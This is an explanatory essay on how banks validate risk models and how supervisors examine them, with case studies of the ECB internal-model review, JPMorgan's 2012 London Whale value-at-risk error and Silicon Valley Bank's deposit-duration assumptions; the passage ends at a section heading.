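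Banks can adjust their models as well as their balance sheets. In the EU-wide test, each bank projects its losses with its own models, under a common scenario and method, and supervisors then challenge the results. In *How EU banks modelled their stress away*, Niepmann and Stebunovs estimated the losses that banks' earlier models would have projected for the 2016 scenario, given the loans the banks held by then. Some banks had projected systematically lower losses than these estimates, and Niepmann and Stebunovs concluded that those banks had manipulated the results, although a bank can also have honest reasons for replacing a model. An article by the ECB (2019) also warned that this kind of test may be prone to "gaming".

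The same 2016 test also seems to have done some good. Kok and co-authors found that banks in the test later reduced their credit risk compared with banks outside it. The reduction was larger where supervisors had questioned a bank more intensively. The study measured intensity by the amount, duration and potential impact of supervisors' contacts with the bank. This is better evidence of cause and effect than a before-and-after comparison. It isn't conclusive, because supervisors presumably pressed the riskiest banks hardest, and those banks had the most risk to shed.

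### Publishing the test in advance

American banks have long known when the stress test would take place, and the Federal Reserve's *Proposals to enhance the transparency and public accountability* (2025) would also let them see its contents beforehand. The Federal Reserve proposed to publish the models it uses to project banks' losses and to take public comments on them, and it opened the 2026 scenarios to comment as well. FindKnowDo's *Fed Proposes Greater Transparency in Stress Testing Framework* reports that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, acknowledged that the threat of litigation had prompted the reforms but argued that the test needed them anyway. The changes should also cut more than 10,000 pages from the average bank's submission.

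The Federal Reserve received five comments on the draft scenarios, according to its *Review of Comments on Proposed 2026 Stress Test Scenarios*. In February 2026 it adopted final versions that were much the same (Federal Reserve, 2026). It also froze banks' stress capital buffers until 2027, when it can recalculate them with models that take account of public comments.

Outsiders who can read the Federal Reserve's models may well find mistakes in them. But a bank that can read the models can also work out which assets they treat too leniently and buy more of those. The bank would not have to change any of its own models to do this, so an examiner sampling from its model inventory would have no reason to notice.

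### Two hundred inspections in the euro area

Large European banks can use their own models to calculate their risk-weighted assets, which determine how much capital they must hold. A model that makes loans look safer therefore saves the bank money. After the 2008 crisis, supervisors worried that banks' models produced very different results for similar risks.

The ECB began its targeted review of internal models in 2016. Between 2017 and 2019, its teams carried out 200 on-site investigations at banks that held more than 85 percent of the assets under its direct supervision. The ECB's *Targeted Review of Internal Models* (2021) reports more than 5,800 findings, about 30 percent of them serious, though the total includes some from a separate review of governance. The teams covered nearly all the models for trading losses and for losses when a trading partner defaults. There were too many credit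 models to inspect them all, so the ECB chose those that covered the most lending or seemed to perform badly.

Supervisors had already approved all these models, and the banks' own validators were supposed to be checking them, but both could miss a common error in calculating average default rates. The rules call for the average of the yearly rates, but some banks divided all the defaults by all the borrowers. In the ECB's example, a bank grows from 500 borrowers to 2,400 over seven years, while the share defaulting each year falls from 5.0 to 2.3 percent. The correct average is 3.1 percent, but the other method gives 2.7 percent because the later years, with lower default rates, have more borrowers. Either figure would look plausible in a validation report, so an examiner would have to check the calculation to catch the mistake.

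The ECB let banks keep using their models, often with conditions. Of the 253 formal decisions it was issuing, 74 percent limited how a bank could use a model or required it to hold more capital. These measures and the model changes that the ECB approved added about €275 billion to banks' risk-weighted assets, a 12 percent increase for the models concerned. The median bank's capital ratio fell by 0.51 percentage points, and the average fell by 0.71.

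Those figures suggest that banks' own interests had not led them to build cautious models. But the ECB picked credit models partly because they looked weak, so the figures are not a fair estimate of the error in all European models. The ECB also acknowledged that some findings came from national supervisors reading the rules differently, or from a lack of clear guidance.

### What was wrong with validation

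In its governance review of 55 banks, the ECB raised 45 formal findings, 14 of them about validation, more than on any other topic. Validators often lacked necessary tests or had not set limits that would show when a model was failing. At some banks, they were not independent enough of the people whose work they checked. Few banks had a comprehensive framework for managing model risk, and almost half had missing or incomplete rules for documenting models.

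All eight banks that modelled losses from defaulting trading partners received findings on validation. At four of them, the model's developers still ran checks such as back-testing, and the validators did not challenge that work enough.

The ECB noted that it usually ordered banks to change a calculation when the rules specified exactly how to do it, but often asked them to document, analyse or justify their approach when they were free to design their own. For instance, if a model separated good borrowers from bad ones well enough but nobody had recorded why the developers chose its inputs, the bank only had to complete the documentation. That is reasonable when the model works, but it means that banks' most open-ended modelling decisions, which are the hardest for an outsider to judge, were the most likely to generate paperwork. Some banks will have discovered real problems while trying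 to justify their choices, but the ECB's figures don't show how many.

For trading models, the ECB tied capital requirements directly to findings. Banks multiply their model's estimate of possible losses by 3 plus an add-on. The ECB set each bank's add-on according to the number and severity of its unresolved findings, and the add-on averaged 0.63 across 30 banks. This gave banks a direct financial reason to resolve cited findings first.

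### What the surveys show

The Risk Management Association (RMA), an American trade body whose successor is ProSight, has surveyed banks' model-risk teams for several years. *The Risk Management Association Survey of Model Risk Management* (2023) covered 53 firms, and RMA (2024) had 100 respondents. ProSight (2026) did not give the number of respondents in its summary, so small differences between the last two surveys may mean little.

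| Practice | RMA, 2024 | ProSight, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Review the riskiest models every year | more than 90% | more than 75% |
| Review lower-risk models every year | just above 80% | more than half |
| Fully validate the riskiest models at least every two years | about 75% | about 75% |
| Name cost as a barrier to doing more validation | 69% | 69% |

The contrast between reviews and full validations is good evidence that supervisors influenced the schedule. The 2011 guidance, SR 11-7, called for yearly reviews but set no interval for full validation. In 2024 banks reviewed low-risk models almost as often as high-risk ones, which is hard to explain by self-interest. The timing of full validations varied far more with risk. The usual interval was two years for the riskiest models, three for the middle tier and five for the lowest. By 2026, about 30 percent of banks did not validate their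 lowest-risk models at all.

ProSight ran its survey before regulators replaced SR 11-7 in April 2026. If yearly reviews of minor models become much rarer under the more flexible new guidance, that will strongly suggest banks had been doing them to satisfy examiners.

Other answers are equally consistent with self-interest. In 2026 the models banks most often placed in their top tier were for expected loan losses and for managing assets and liabilities, including interest-rate risk. Mistakes in these models can cost a bank a lot of money whether or not anyone examines them. Smaller firms also told RMA that they were investing both for their own purposes and to satisfy regulators, and most banks would probably say the same.

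Staffing has not kept up with the work. In 2024, banks with more than $250 billion in assets had an average of 115 people validating models and said they needed another 18. In the survey published in 2023, the median firm had two model developers for every validator. Banks of every size told ProSight in 2026 that they were still short of staff.

The system is weakest for the models that banks buy. Almost nine in ten respondents to ProSight's survey outsource some of the work of developing, running or checking models. But 48 percent said no more than a tenth of their vendors provide evidence of independent validation. Only 2 percent thought vendors explain the hidden parts of their models very well, and that figure has hardly changed in three years.

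When a vendor falls short, banks mostly respond by updating their own records. Fifty-four percent issue a validation finding and 49 percent reconsider the model's risk rating, while only 14 percent stop using the vendor. Over the previous three years, 96 percent had not ended any vendor relationship for this reason. A bank can show an examiner a well-documented finding about a vendor's model and still know very little about how the model works.

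### More validation, but better models?

Some of the extra checking found problems. Almost 90 percent of RMA's respondents in 2024 had found problems through their regular reviews, although most said this happened less than half the time. In 2026, 40 percent of ProSight's respondents said they would stop using a model if a review found a serious enough problem. These answers don't show whether the problems found were important, or how many the reviews missed.

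The ECB had somewhat better evidence. After its review, banks' estimates of how much they would lose on defaulted loans to large companies varied less from bank to bank. Reducing that variation was one of the review's main aims, but similar estimates are not necessarily accurate.

Daniel Tarullo, a former Federal Reserve governor, argues in *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?* that efforts to systematize supervision can discourage examiners from using their judgment. This may both weaken control of risk and create more unnecessary work for banks. He relies heavily on three bank failures in 2023, and accepts that a few cases are not enough to condemn supervision as a whole.

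None of these surveys or reviews compared models' forecasts with later outcomes before and after banks expanded their validation teams, which would be the direct way to settle the matter. Banks' back-testing should supply the data, but it was among the areas where the ECB most often found deficiencies. Many banks had used poor methods or left out relevant portfolios. At five of the eight banks that modelled losses from defaulting trading partners, the back-tests gave unsatisfactory results.

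## JPMorgan's 2012 trading loss: a flawed risk model approved under pressure

In 2012 JPMorgan Chase, the largest bank in the United States, lost about $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, which are contracts that pay out when companies default. The loss arose in its Chief Investment Office, which mainly invested deposits that the bank had not lent out. The press called the trader responsible the "London Whale" because his positions were so large. The loss never put the bank in danger, and it still earned $21.3 billion that year. The investigations that followed left an unusually full public record of how the bank approved a bad risk model and what its examiners were doing at the time.

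Most of what is known about the model comes from a report that a task force of JPMorgan's own managers published in January 2013. *JPMorgan's London Whale review* (Gandel, 2013) called the report an inside job, noting that its views on the chief executive, Jamie Dimon, matched the conclusions he had already reached about himself. This is a good reason to distrust the report on who was to blame, but much less reason to distrust its account of the model, which is very specific and embarrassing for the bank. In March 2013 the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades*, which drew on internal emails and supervisors' records.

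The Treasury's Office of Inspector General (OIG) then reviewed the OCC's supervision of JPMorgan's national bank. The Federal Reserve's OIG reviewed the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's supervision of the holding company. Both published their reports with many passages blacked out.

### The portfolio and its limit

The Chief Investment Office began trading credit derivatives in 2006, and from 2007 to 2011 the trades earned about $2.5 billion. By the start of 2011 the bank had shrunk the portfolio to a net face value of $4 billion. The portfolio then grew to $51 billion by the end of the year and $157 billion by the end of March 2012, according to the Senate subcommittee.

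The last tripling began as an attempt to reduce risk. Managers wanted the office to cut its risk-weighted assets, which would lower the bank's capital requirement. Instead of selling positions, the traders bought new ones that were supposed to offset the old. This made the portfolio bigger and riskier, and removed the protection against defaults that it was originally meant to provide.

The office's main risk limit was a cap on value-at-risk, an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose in a day under fairly normal conditions. JPMorgan used a 95 percent confidence level, so a value-at-risk of $95 million meant the office could expect to lose more than that on about one trading day in twenty.

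### Two weeks in January

The office's limit was $95 million, and the limit for the whole bank was $125 million. In mid-January 2012 the growing portfolio pushed both figures over their limits, and the bank-wide breach lasted four days. Dimon and the bank's chief risk officer approved an increase in the bank-wide limit to $140 million until January 31.

A replacement for the office's value-at-risk model was already in development. One of the traders thought the existing model overstated the portfolio's risk, and in 2011 he had asked a quantitative specialist in London to build a better one. The specialist had never built a value-at-risk model, had little help, and at times reported to the trader. In January the trader urged the specialist by email to "keep the pressure on" the bank's model reviewers.

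A separate unit, the Model Review Group, approved the model on January 30, one day before the temporary limit expired. The task force found some evidence that the reviewers had hurried because of the pressure and may have been more willing to overlook operational flaws.

The review group had seen some of those flaws. The model ran on Excel spreadsheets, and someone had to copy and paste data between them by hand. The group approved it anyway, on the understanding that the office would later automate the process, but the office did not. The group also required only limited back-testing, because the office lacked the data for more. It did not compare the new model's results with the old one's, reasoning that the new model was more sophisticated and so should be more accurate.

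The comparison would have been striking:

| Value-at-risk of the Chief Investment Office | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Late January 2012 | $132 million | $66 million |
| Average, first quarter of 2012 | $129 million | $67 million |

The new model ended the breach without the office selling anything. JPMorgan reported the $67 million average to investors in April. On May 10, when it disclosed a loss of about $2 billion, it went back to the old model and restated the average as $129 million.

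### Dividing by the sum

JPMorgan's reviewers found the formula error after the losses had become large. The model required an estimate of how much certain default-related rates moved from day to day. To express a move as a proportion, the specialist meant to subtract the old rate from the new one and divide by the average of the two, but the spreadsheet divided by their sum.

The sum of two numbers is always twice their average, so every move came out at exactly half its true size. With invented rates over four days:

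| Old rate → new rate | Change | Divided by the average (intended) | Divided by the sum (actual) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 → 110 | +10 | +9.5% | +4.8% |
| 110 → 99 | −11 | −10.5% | −5.3% |
| 99 → 108 | +9 | +8.7% | +4.3% |
| Typical size of a move (root mean square) | | 9.6% | 4.8% |

Suppose a simple position loses $10 million for every 1 percent move against it. If moves follow a bell curve, the worst day in twenty brings a move at least 1.65 times the typical one, so the correct value-at-risk is about $158 million. The faulty formula gives $79 million. That figure doesn't look wrong on its own, and it still rises and falls with the market as it should.

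The error may not explain the entire drop from $132 million to $66 million. The task force thought the error had probably halved the measured volatility, but it could not establish whether the error affected every instrument or when it had entered the spreadsheet, and it expected other changes to have offset part of the effect. People also changed the formulas and code often, with weak controls, so the version the reviewers approved may not have contained the error.

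A proper back-test could have caught the model's error. If the true value-at-risk is twice the reported figure and daily moves follow a bell curve, losses exceed the reported figure on about one day in five instead of one in twenty, or about eight times in 40 trading days instead of two. A validator who kept checking the model after approval could have seen this pattern by the end of March, though the portfolio had tripled by then.

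### A validation that existed on paper

By January 2012, the SR 11-7 guidance had been in force for nine months, and on paper JPMorgan had much of what it called for: a model review policy, a review group outside the trading desk, a written approval and a list of open items. The bank would have had a validation file to give any examiner who requested it.

The file would even have been a fairly honest record, since it included the need to automate the spreadsheets. But the review lacked the "effective challenge" that the guidance described. The reviewers were independent enough to refuse the model but gave way on its operational problems. They also seem to have sincerely believed that the model was an improvement, which made them less curious about a result that suited the desk so well.

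A flawed model that has been approved is harder for examiners to detect than one that was never validated. An examiner would have needed to ask why value-at-risk had fallen by half while the portfolio was growing, or to open the spreadsheets, because checking that the approval existed would not have revealed the flaws.

### Notices that the OCC did not pursue

In January 2012 JPMorgan sent the OCC routine notices showing that value-at-risk had exceeded its limits and that a new model was about to lower the figure. The Senate subcommittee found that OCC examiners did not follow up on them. From January to April, JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office exceeded its risk limits and warning levels more than 330 times.

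There had been earlier signs too. Treasury OIG's *OCC Needs to Strengthen Supervision of Trading Activities* (2014) describes three that the OCC let pass:

- In July 2010 OCC examiners reviewed the office's investment portfolios. They issued an MRA because the office lacked risk-management policies. The bank's response was unsatisfactory, and the OCC neither challenged it nor checked whether the bank had fixed the problem.
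- Examiners had concerns about the internal auditors who covered the office, but did not issue an MRA or widen their review. They planned to look again in the next supervisory cycle, in 2012.
- Bank reports available to examiners showed rising risk in the portfolio, including an unprecedented gain in late 2011, and examiners did not ask for an explanation.

That gain, about $400 million, came from American Airlines' bankruptcy. According to the Senate subcommittee, the OCC later called the position "pretty risky" because it would have expired worthless if the airline had defaulted three weeks later. The gain brought no questions, though a loss of the same size on the same kind of bet surely would have. The OCC's internal review, completed in October 2012, advised examiners to investigate outsized gains in future.

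The neglected MRA suggests that examiners' written findings do not always direct a bank's effort. It identified a real weakness in the office that later had the losses, 18 months before they occurred, but apparently had little effect. The OCC's procedures set no time limit for following up on an MRA, so the bank could give a weak response and wait. A bank probably directs effort toward a finding only when it expects someone to check. In March 2014, the OCC issued procedures for trading and derivatives that require examiners to give each MRA a due date and check its status every quarter.

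The examiners told Treasury OIG that they supervised trading by judgment, without a set of procedures, and the OIG thought that judgment alone could lead them to underestimate a desk's risk. Hsu complained of the opposite problem, cautious supervisors who fall back on checklists. Here, a routine instruction to ask about every large limit breach and every halved risk figure might have helped more than experience did. The OCC's 2014 procedures came close to this, advising daily review of profits, losses and limit breaches at banks with large, complex trading operations.

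The bank was partly to blame. The OCC's internal review concluded that managers in the bank's investment office had not been forthcoming about their strategy. The Senate subcommittee found that the office did not send the OCC its regular monthly reports for February and March 2012, and that the OCC did not notice until the press had broken the story. In January 2013 the OCC and the Federal Reserve ordered JPMorgan to correct its controls. JPMorgan said in a regulatory filing that its own reviews had recommended many of the required steps. Later that year the OCC fined the bank $300 million. The Federal Reserve Board fined it another $200 million, citing the bank's failure to tell its directors and the Federal Reserve about weaknesses that managers had already identified.

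### Examinations that the New York Fed did not carry out

The New York Fed saw the danger earlier than the OCC and did less about it. The Federal Reserve OIG's *The Board Should Enhance Its Supervisory Processes* (2014) traces three occasions when its staff, or colleagues elsewhere in the Federal Reserve, concluded that somebody should examine the Chief Investment Office:

| Year | What staff planned or recommended | What happened |
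|---|---|---|
| 2008 | A "discovery review", or first look, at the office's trading for its own profit | A Federal Reserve committee told teams to reconsider their priorities, and the team monitored the office instead |
| 2009 | A full-scope examination, recommended after a horizontal review noted big staffing changes in the office's market-risk unit | It was not put into the plan, and the OIG found no document explaining why |
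| 2010 | A target examination of the office's governance, appetite for risk and risk management | In December another committee asked teams to reconsider their plans, and the examination did not take place |

The OIG gave three reasons, one of which was a shortage of staff. During the financial crisis, the New York Fed sent its examiners to the banks in the most trouble. JPMorgan was healthier than its rivals, so the team examining it struggled to justify asking for more staff. The bank had also just bought Bear Stearns, an investment bank, and Washington Mutual, a large mortgage lender. Under guidance for 2010, Federal Reserve examiners were to leave low-risk businesses alone unless something had raised a serious concern.

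The planning process also didn't require anyone to record why an examination was dropped or to get approval for dropping it. In 2009 the team relied on a review by JPMorgan's internal auditors that predated the recommendation for a full examination. The OIG thought the team relied too heavily on that review, because the newer evidence about staff turnover gave a reason to question it.

In the summer of 2011, the New York Fed replaced almost the entire team. Two people stayed, and neither had worked on the office's governance or market risk. The handover took about six weeks, though a senior OCC examiner told the OIG that it takes about 18 months to get to know JPMorgan. When the old and new teams met to discuss the office, they did not mention the abandoned 2008 review or the 2009 recommendation.

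The new team's first major task was CCAR, the annual capital-plan review, which occupied it from November 2011 until February or March 2012. During those months, the traders tripled the portfolio and the bank replaced its value-at-risk model. Staff described a tension between system-wide exercises like this and work on one bank's particular risks. Others defended giving CCAR priority, pointing out that it had shown JPMorgan could withstand a loss about four and a half times as large as the one it suffered. They were right about the bank's solvency, but the review did not assess whether one of its offices was about to incur a loss.

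The New York Fed did not tell the OCC about any of the three proposals, although the two teams shared office space. Staff described turf battles, and the OCC once refused to let New York Fed examiners join its examination of the Chief Investment Office. The New York Fed later objected that the OCC had repeatedly assured it that the office's controls worked well. But the OCC had concentrated on the office's much larger investment portfolio, which grew from $70 billion to $350 billion after 2008 as deposits rose. Examiners therefore reviewed the office without reviewing its credit derivatives.

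The legal structure made this gap easier to miss. The traders made their deals through the national bank, which the OCC supervised. At the end of each month, the bank moved the positions to a subsidiary that the Federal Reserve was responsible for examining. Treasury OIG found that OCC examiners did not know what the Federal Reserve required for such subsidiaries, or whether it reviewed the transfers.

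Between examinations, both teams at the New York Fed relied on continuous monitoring, which meant meeting with managers and reading the bank's reports. Several staff did not know what this monitoring was supposed to produce. One told the Federal Reserve OIG that it could mean "20 different things to 20 different people." Staff learned how large the trades were from newspaper articles on April 6, 2012.

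The New York Fed also complained that the OIG was substituting its own priorities for the supervisors'. The OIG replied that it had not judged whether the New York Fed was wrong to put other work first, and that it could not predict whether any of the missing examinations would have found the weaknesses. Its firmest criticism was that a team too busy to examine something it considers risky should at least tell the other supervisor.

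### Trading pressure or examination incentives?

The simplest explanation for the bad model is that a trading desk wanted a lower risk estimate and got it. The timing strongly supports this, because the deadline that mattered was January 31, 2012, when the bank's self-imposed temporary limit expired. Nothing in the public record suggests that anyone rushed the model to be ready for an examiner or wrote the approval to impress one. The desk would have had the same reason to push for the model even without supervisors.

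Regulation added to the pressure through capital requirements. The bank wanted to reduce its risk-weighted assets, which helped push the traders into their complicated strategy. A bank without such a requirement might have sold the positions or left them alone.

Pressure from traders doesn't fully explain the approval. Desks at every large bank would like lower risk figures, which is why banks have independent reviewers. JPMorgan's reviewers approved the new model partly because they were rushed and partly because they thought it was better than the old one. Years of producing validation files for examiners may also have taught them to accept a written list of unresolved problems in place of fixes. The evidence neither supports nor rules this out, and overconfidence alone would have led them to produce the same file.

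Examination routines explain why nobody outside the bank prevented the loss much better than they explain how the bank spent its own time. The OCC postponed a second review of internal audit until its next cycle. The New York Fed's team was working on a mandatory exercise during the worst months, and system-wide priorities had displaced earlier examinations.

Even so, the planned examinations might not have helped with the model, because they dated from 2008 to 2010 and would have covered its predecessor. They could have found the broader weaknesses, such as missing policies and limits that were too coarse. JPMorgan later added 25 detailed limits to the portfolio, some of which might have stopped the traders much earlier, whatever the value-at-risk model showed. Treasury OIG believed a stronger and faster response from the OCC might have limited the losses.

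Examiners had a little over nine weeks, from January 30 to April 6, to catch the faulty model before newspapers reported the trades. An annual examination, whether on a fixed or random date, would have had less than a one-in-five chance of falling in that window. The OCC had received notice of the new model in January.

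## Silicon Valley Bank: findings about process while model assumptions changed

In April 2022, Silicon Valley Bank's managers changed an assumption that made the bank's interest-rate risk look smaller. Examiners had about eleven months to notice the change before the bank failed on March 10, 2023, compared with about nine weeks to notice the faulty risk model at JPMorgan. The Federal Reserve OIG's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) lists 12 examinations that supervisors began at the bank in 2022, including one on model risk.

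The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco and California's state regulator jointly supervised Silicon Valley Bank. Seven weeks after the bank failed, the Federal Reserve published a review of its own work and released many of its normally confidential letters to the bank. The Federal Reserve's *Preface* (2023) cautions that the review was written quickly and with the benefit of hindsight. The OIG published its review in September 2023, and Tarullo revisited both reviews and the letters in 2026.

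### A bank that needed its depositors to stay

Silicon Valley Bank served technology and life-science start-ups and the venture capital funds that financed them. When those funds invested heavily in start-ups in 2020 and 2021, the start-ups deposited the money at the bank. The bank's assets grew 271 percent from the end of 2018 to the end of 2021, compared with 29 percent for the banking industry, according to the Federal Reserve's *Evolution of Silicon Valley Bank*. By the end of 2022, 94 percent of its deposits were uninsured, compared with 41 percent at other large banks. Those customers could lose money if the bank failed, so they had strong reason to withdraw their deposits at the first sign of trouble.

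The bank put much of the money into long-term bonds backed by the US government or its agencies. It classified most of them as "held to maturity", an accounting category that lets a bank carry bonds at cost as long as it does not sell them. When interest rates rose in 2022, the unrealized losses on these bonds grew from $1.3 billion to $15.2 billion in a year, almost as much as the bank's equity capital of $15.5 billion. Its main regulatory capital ratio, which did not reflect those losses, was 12 percent, above the 10 percent average for similar banks.

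### How an assumption about deposits shrinks a loss

A bond that pays 2 percent a year loses value when new bonds start to pay 4 percent, because buyers will take the old one only at a discount. The discount is bigger if the old bond has longer left to run. A bond's *duration*, measured in years, is roughly the percentage its price falls when rates rise by one percentage point. Silicon Valley Bank's held-to-maturity bonds had an average duration of 6.2 years, so a rise of one percentage point would lower their value by about 6 percent.

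By contrast, rising rates make deposits more valuable to the bank if customers leave their money in accounts that pay little or nothing, because borrowing the same money elsewhere would cost more. The gain depends on how long customers keep their money there, which the bank can't know in advance and has to assume.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bank has $100 million of bonds with a duration of 6 years, $90 million of deposits that pay no interest, and $10 million of capital. Rates rise by 2 percentage points:

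| | Deposits leave at once | Deposits stay 2 years | Deposits stay 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on the bonds | $12.0 million | $12.0 million | $12.0 million |
| Gain from cheap deposits | $0 | $3.6 million | $9.0 million |
| Net loss | $12.0 million | $8.4 million | $3.0 million |
| Net loss as a share of capital | 120% | 84% | 30% |

Changing the assumption from 2 years to 5 cuts the estimated loss by almost two-thirds, although the bank owns the same bonds. If its internal limit were 50 percent of capital, the change would also bring the bank back within that limit.

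Silicon Valley Bank had exceeded its own limits on long-term interest-rate risk on and off since 2017. According to the Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary*, in April 2022 it similarly dealt with the breach by making "counterintuitive" assumptions about the duration of its deposits instead of reducing the risk. Rising rates normally give customers a reason to move their money sooner, and the bank had little experience of how its newest depositors would behave.

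JPMorgan's investment office had also ended a limit breach by changing a model, but that model had a formula error that anyone with the spreadsheet could have checked for. A validator at Silicon Valley Bank would have had to challenge a forecast of customers' behavior, which is much harder to prove wrong.

The bank relied on its depositors in other calculations too. In early 2022 it expected rising rates to increase its net interest income, the difference between what it earns on loans and bonds and what it pays for funding. By October it was forecasting a decline. Customers were moving money into accounts that paid interest, and the bank's wholesale borrowing had risen from $121 million in the first quarter to $18.4 billion. After the bank began failing its own liquidity stress test in July, it switched to less conservative assumptions in that test as well. It also removed its interest-rate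 hedges, contracts that would have gained value as rates rose, because it expected rates to fall again.

Tarullo, drawing on the economist Andrew Metrick, notes that the bank reported capital of about $15 billion at the end of 2022, but would have had about minus $3 billion if its bonds had been valued at market prices. Its low-interest deposits could have made up for some of that loss, but only if customers kept their money there. On March 9, 2023, they withdrew $42 billion.

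### What happened, and when

The dates below come from the Federal Reserve OIG and the Federal Reserve. A rating of 1 is the best.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2019 | Examiners rated the bank 2 overall and 1 for liquidity, with one finding on liquidity management |
| 2020 | Supervisors judged the bank low-risk and canceled five target examinations during the pandemic; assets reached $113 billion |
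| February 2021 | Examiners issued three MRIAs on technology and planned an enforcement agreement, which they later dropped |
| May 2021 | Ratings stayed at 2 overall and 1 for liquidity |
| June 2021 | The bank moved from the regional-bank program to the large-bank program |
| November 2021 | The new team issued six findings on liquidity |
| March 2022 | Interest rates began to rise from 0.25 percent, reaching 4.5 percent in December |
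| April 2022 | Managers changed the deposit assumptions |
| May 2022 | Examiners issued three MRIAs on the board, risk management and internal audit |
| June 2022 | Federal Reserve analysts named the bank among those with the largest unrealized bond losses |
| August 2022 | An examination of model risk ended with no findings; the overall rating fell to 3 and liquidity to 2 |
| November 2022 | Examiners issued a finding on the interest-rate model |
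| March 8, 2023 | The bank announced a $1.8 billion loss on bond sales and a plan to raise capital |
| March 10, 2023 | California's regulator closed the bank |

The two reviews disagree about when the bank changed supervisory programs. The Federal Reserve gives February 2021, while the OIG gives June, when the bank's average assets over four quarters passed $100 billion. Either way, the new supervisory team took over a bank with good ratings and was not fully staffed until August 2022.

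Supervisors met the required examination schedule throughout. Three examinations were under way in April 2022, on governance, money laundering and capital planning. An examination on a different date would probably have missed the new assumption too, unless examiners asked about interest rates.

The model-risk examination ran from July 18 to August 11, 2022. It produced no findings, so examiners told the bank the result in person and did not write a report. Three months later, other examiners wrote that the bank's interest-rate simulations were "not reliable". The OIG does not explain which models the summer examination covered. The examiners may have checked the interest-rate model and missed the problem, or chosen other models from the inventory.

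### Findings, observations and unfinished work

The bank had 31 open findings on safety and soundness when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. The Federal Reserve does not divide them by subject in its summary, but the two reviews between them describe these 16, some of which the bank may have resolved before March 2023:

| Date | Findings | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| March 2019 | 1 | Managing liquidity with a concentrated group of depositors |
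| February 2021 | 3 | Technology risk, technology assets and vendors |
| May 2021 | 2 | Risk-management frameworks and internal credit review |
| November 2021 | 6 | Liquidity management, including stress tests and emergency funding plans |
| May 2022 | 3 | Board oversight, risk management and internal audit |
| November 2022 | 1 | The interest-rate model |

All 16 findings were about how the bank measured, managed or oversaw its risks. Judging by the reviews' descriptions, examiners used none of them to tell the bank to hold fewer long-term bonds or find steadier funding. The list may understate how much examiners focused on process, because the Federal Reserve left a substantial amount of examination work on technology out of its review.

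Some of the findings about process mattered a good deal. The liquidity findings covered emergency funding plans, and in its last days the bank struggled to carry out its own plan. In 2022 it had not tested its ability to borrow from the Federal Reserve, and it did not have the right collateral arrangements. The Federal Reserve judged that better preparation would probably not have saved the bank but could have made its failure more orderly.

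Examiners noticed weaknesses in Silicon Valley Bank's management of interest-rate risk as early as 2020, but until November 2022 they raised these weaknesses only in nonbinding written advisories or spoken remarks. They did not consider interest rates a material risk at the bank until late 2022, so they never examined the subject thoroughly.

Other Federal Reserve staff were more worried. The Federal Reserve's *Additional Topics* describes an internal report from late 2021 that recorded Silicon Valley Bank's breach of its interest-rate limit. In June 2022, analysts ranked banks by their unrealized bond losses relative to capital, and Silicon Valley Bank was larger than any bank ranked above it. Yet in August, the bank's examiners wrote that its large holdings of cash and bonds reduced some of the risks of its rapid growth. This would have been reasonable if the main danger had been borrowers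 defaulting, but it ignored how much the bank would lose if it had to sell the bonds.

An automated planning tool also influenced what examiners looked at. The regional program used a system called Bank Exams Tailored to Risk to suggest how many hours to spend on each subject. The Federal Reserve OIG gives its recommendations for Silicon Valley Bank:

| Recommended hours | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
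| Credit | 3,920 | 2,880 |
| Liquidity | 50 | 50 |
| All subjects | 4,870 | 3,920 |

Examiners spent more time than this in total, 7,919 hours in 2019 and 6,872 in 2020. But some felt they had to accept the tool's recommendations, which one Federal Reserve Bank employee called "a detrimental handcuff." The Federal Reserve had built the tool for banks with less than $10 billion in assets, and an official said nobody had tested it on larger ones. SR 11-7 told banks to guard against this kind of model misuse.

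When the bank failed, supervisors still had several steps in progress or planned:

- They had scheduled an in-depth review of interest-rate risk for May 2023.
- In November 2022 they had discussed lowering the bank's rating for sensitivity to market risk from 2 to 3. They were waiting to tell the bank until they issued all its ratings in early 2023.
- They had spent more than seven months on a memorandum of understanding about the board, risk management, technology, liquidity, vendors and internal audit. The draft is dated March 10, 2023, the day the bank failed.
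- A horizontal review of liquidity had begun in January. The Federal Reserve thought supervisors had wanted its results before taking a harder line.

The examination cycle did harm at Silicon Valley Bank because supervisors held back conclusions they had already reached until the next scheduled rating or review. Finishing the memorandum sooner might not have helped much, because it did not list interest-rate risk among its subjects.

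There is less evidence on whether findings drew the bank's own attention away from interest rates. The Federal Reserve concluded that the bank's board often treated findings as a compliance exercise, which is close to what the theory predicts. But managers had a simpler reason to leave the bonds alone, because their pay depended on short-term earnings and shareholder returns and included no measure of risk. The Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas* likewise found that managers focused on profit and short-term measures of risk.

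There is better evidence that the examiners' own attention was displaced. One examiner told the OIG that the team had proposed an in-depth review of interest-rate risk but gave priority to serious problems in governance, risk management and internal audit.

### Did examiners look at the wrong things?

In testimony published by the House Oversight Committee (2023), Jeremy Newell of the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, said examiners had been assertive, "just not about the risks that were SVB's undoing." In his view, they had concentrated on compliance processes, governance and immaterial risks. Bowman of the Federal Reserve has criticized supervision in general on similar grounds. In a June 2025 speech cited by Tarullo, she said she wanted less attention to "processes" and "documentation".

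The Federal Reserve OIG partly agreed. Staff told the OIG that large-bank examiners tended to look at risk management more than financial results. One official said the team was pointing out weak risk management while more serious problems were developing.

The regional examiners who supervised the bank until 2021 made the opposite mistake. They noticed that risk management was not keeping up with growth, but kept rating managers as satisfactory because the financial results were good. They gave liquidity the top rating because the bank held so many assets it could sell. The deposits even looked stable under one of their standard measures, which did not account for how many were uninsured.

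So attention to the balance sheet would not have been enough. The bank's bonds were safe from default and its capital ratio was high, and the danger was obvious only to someone who doubted that the deposits would stay. Supervisors apparently shared the bank's belief that its customers were loyal. Properly validating the interest-rate model would have required questioning that belief, and validation is the kind of work that critics tend to call "process."

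### Or did they act too slowly?

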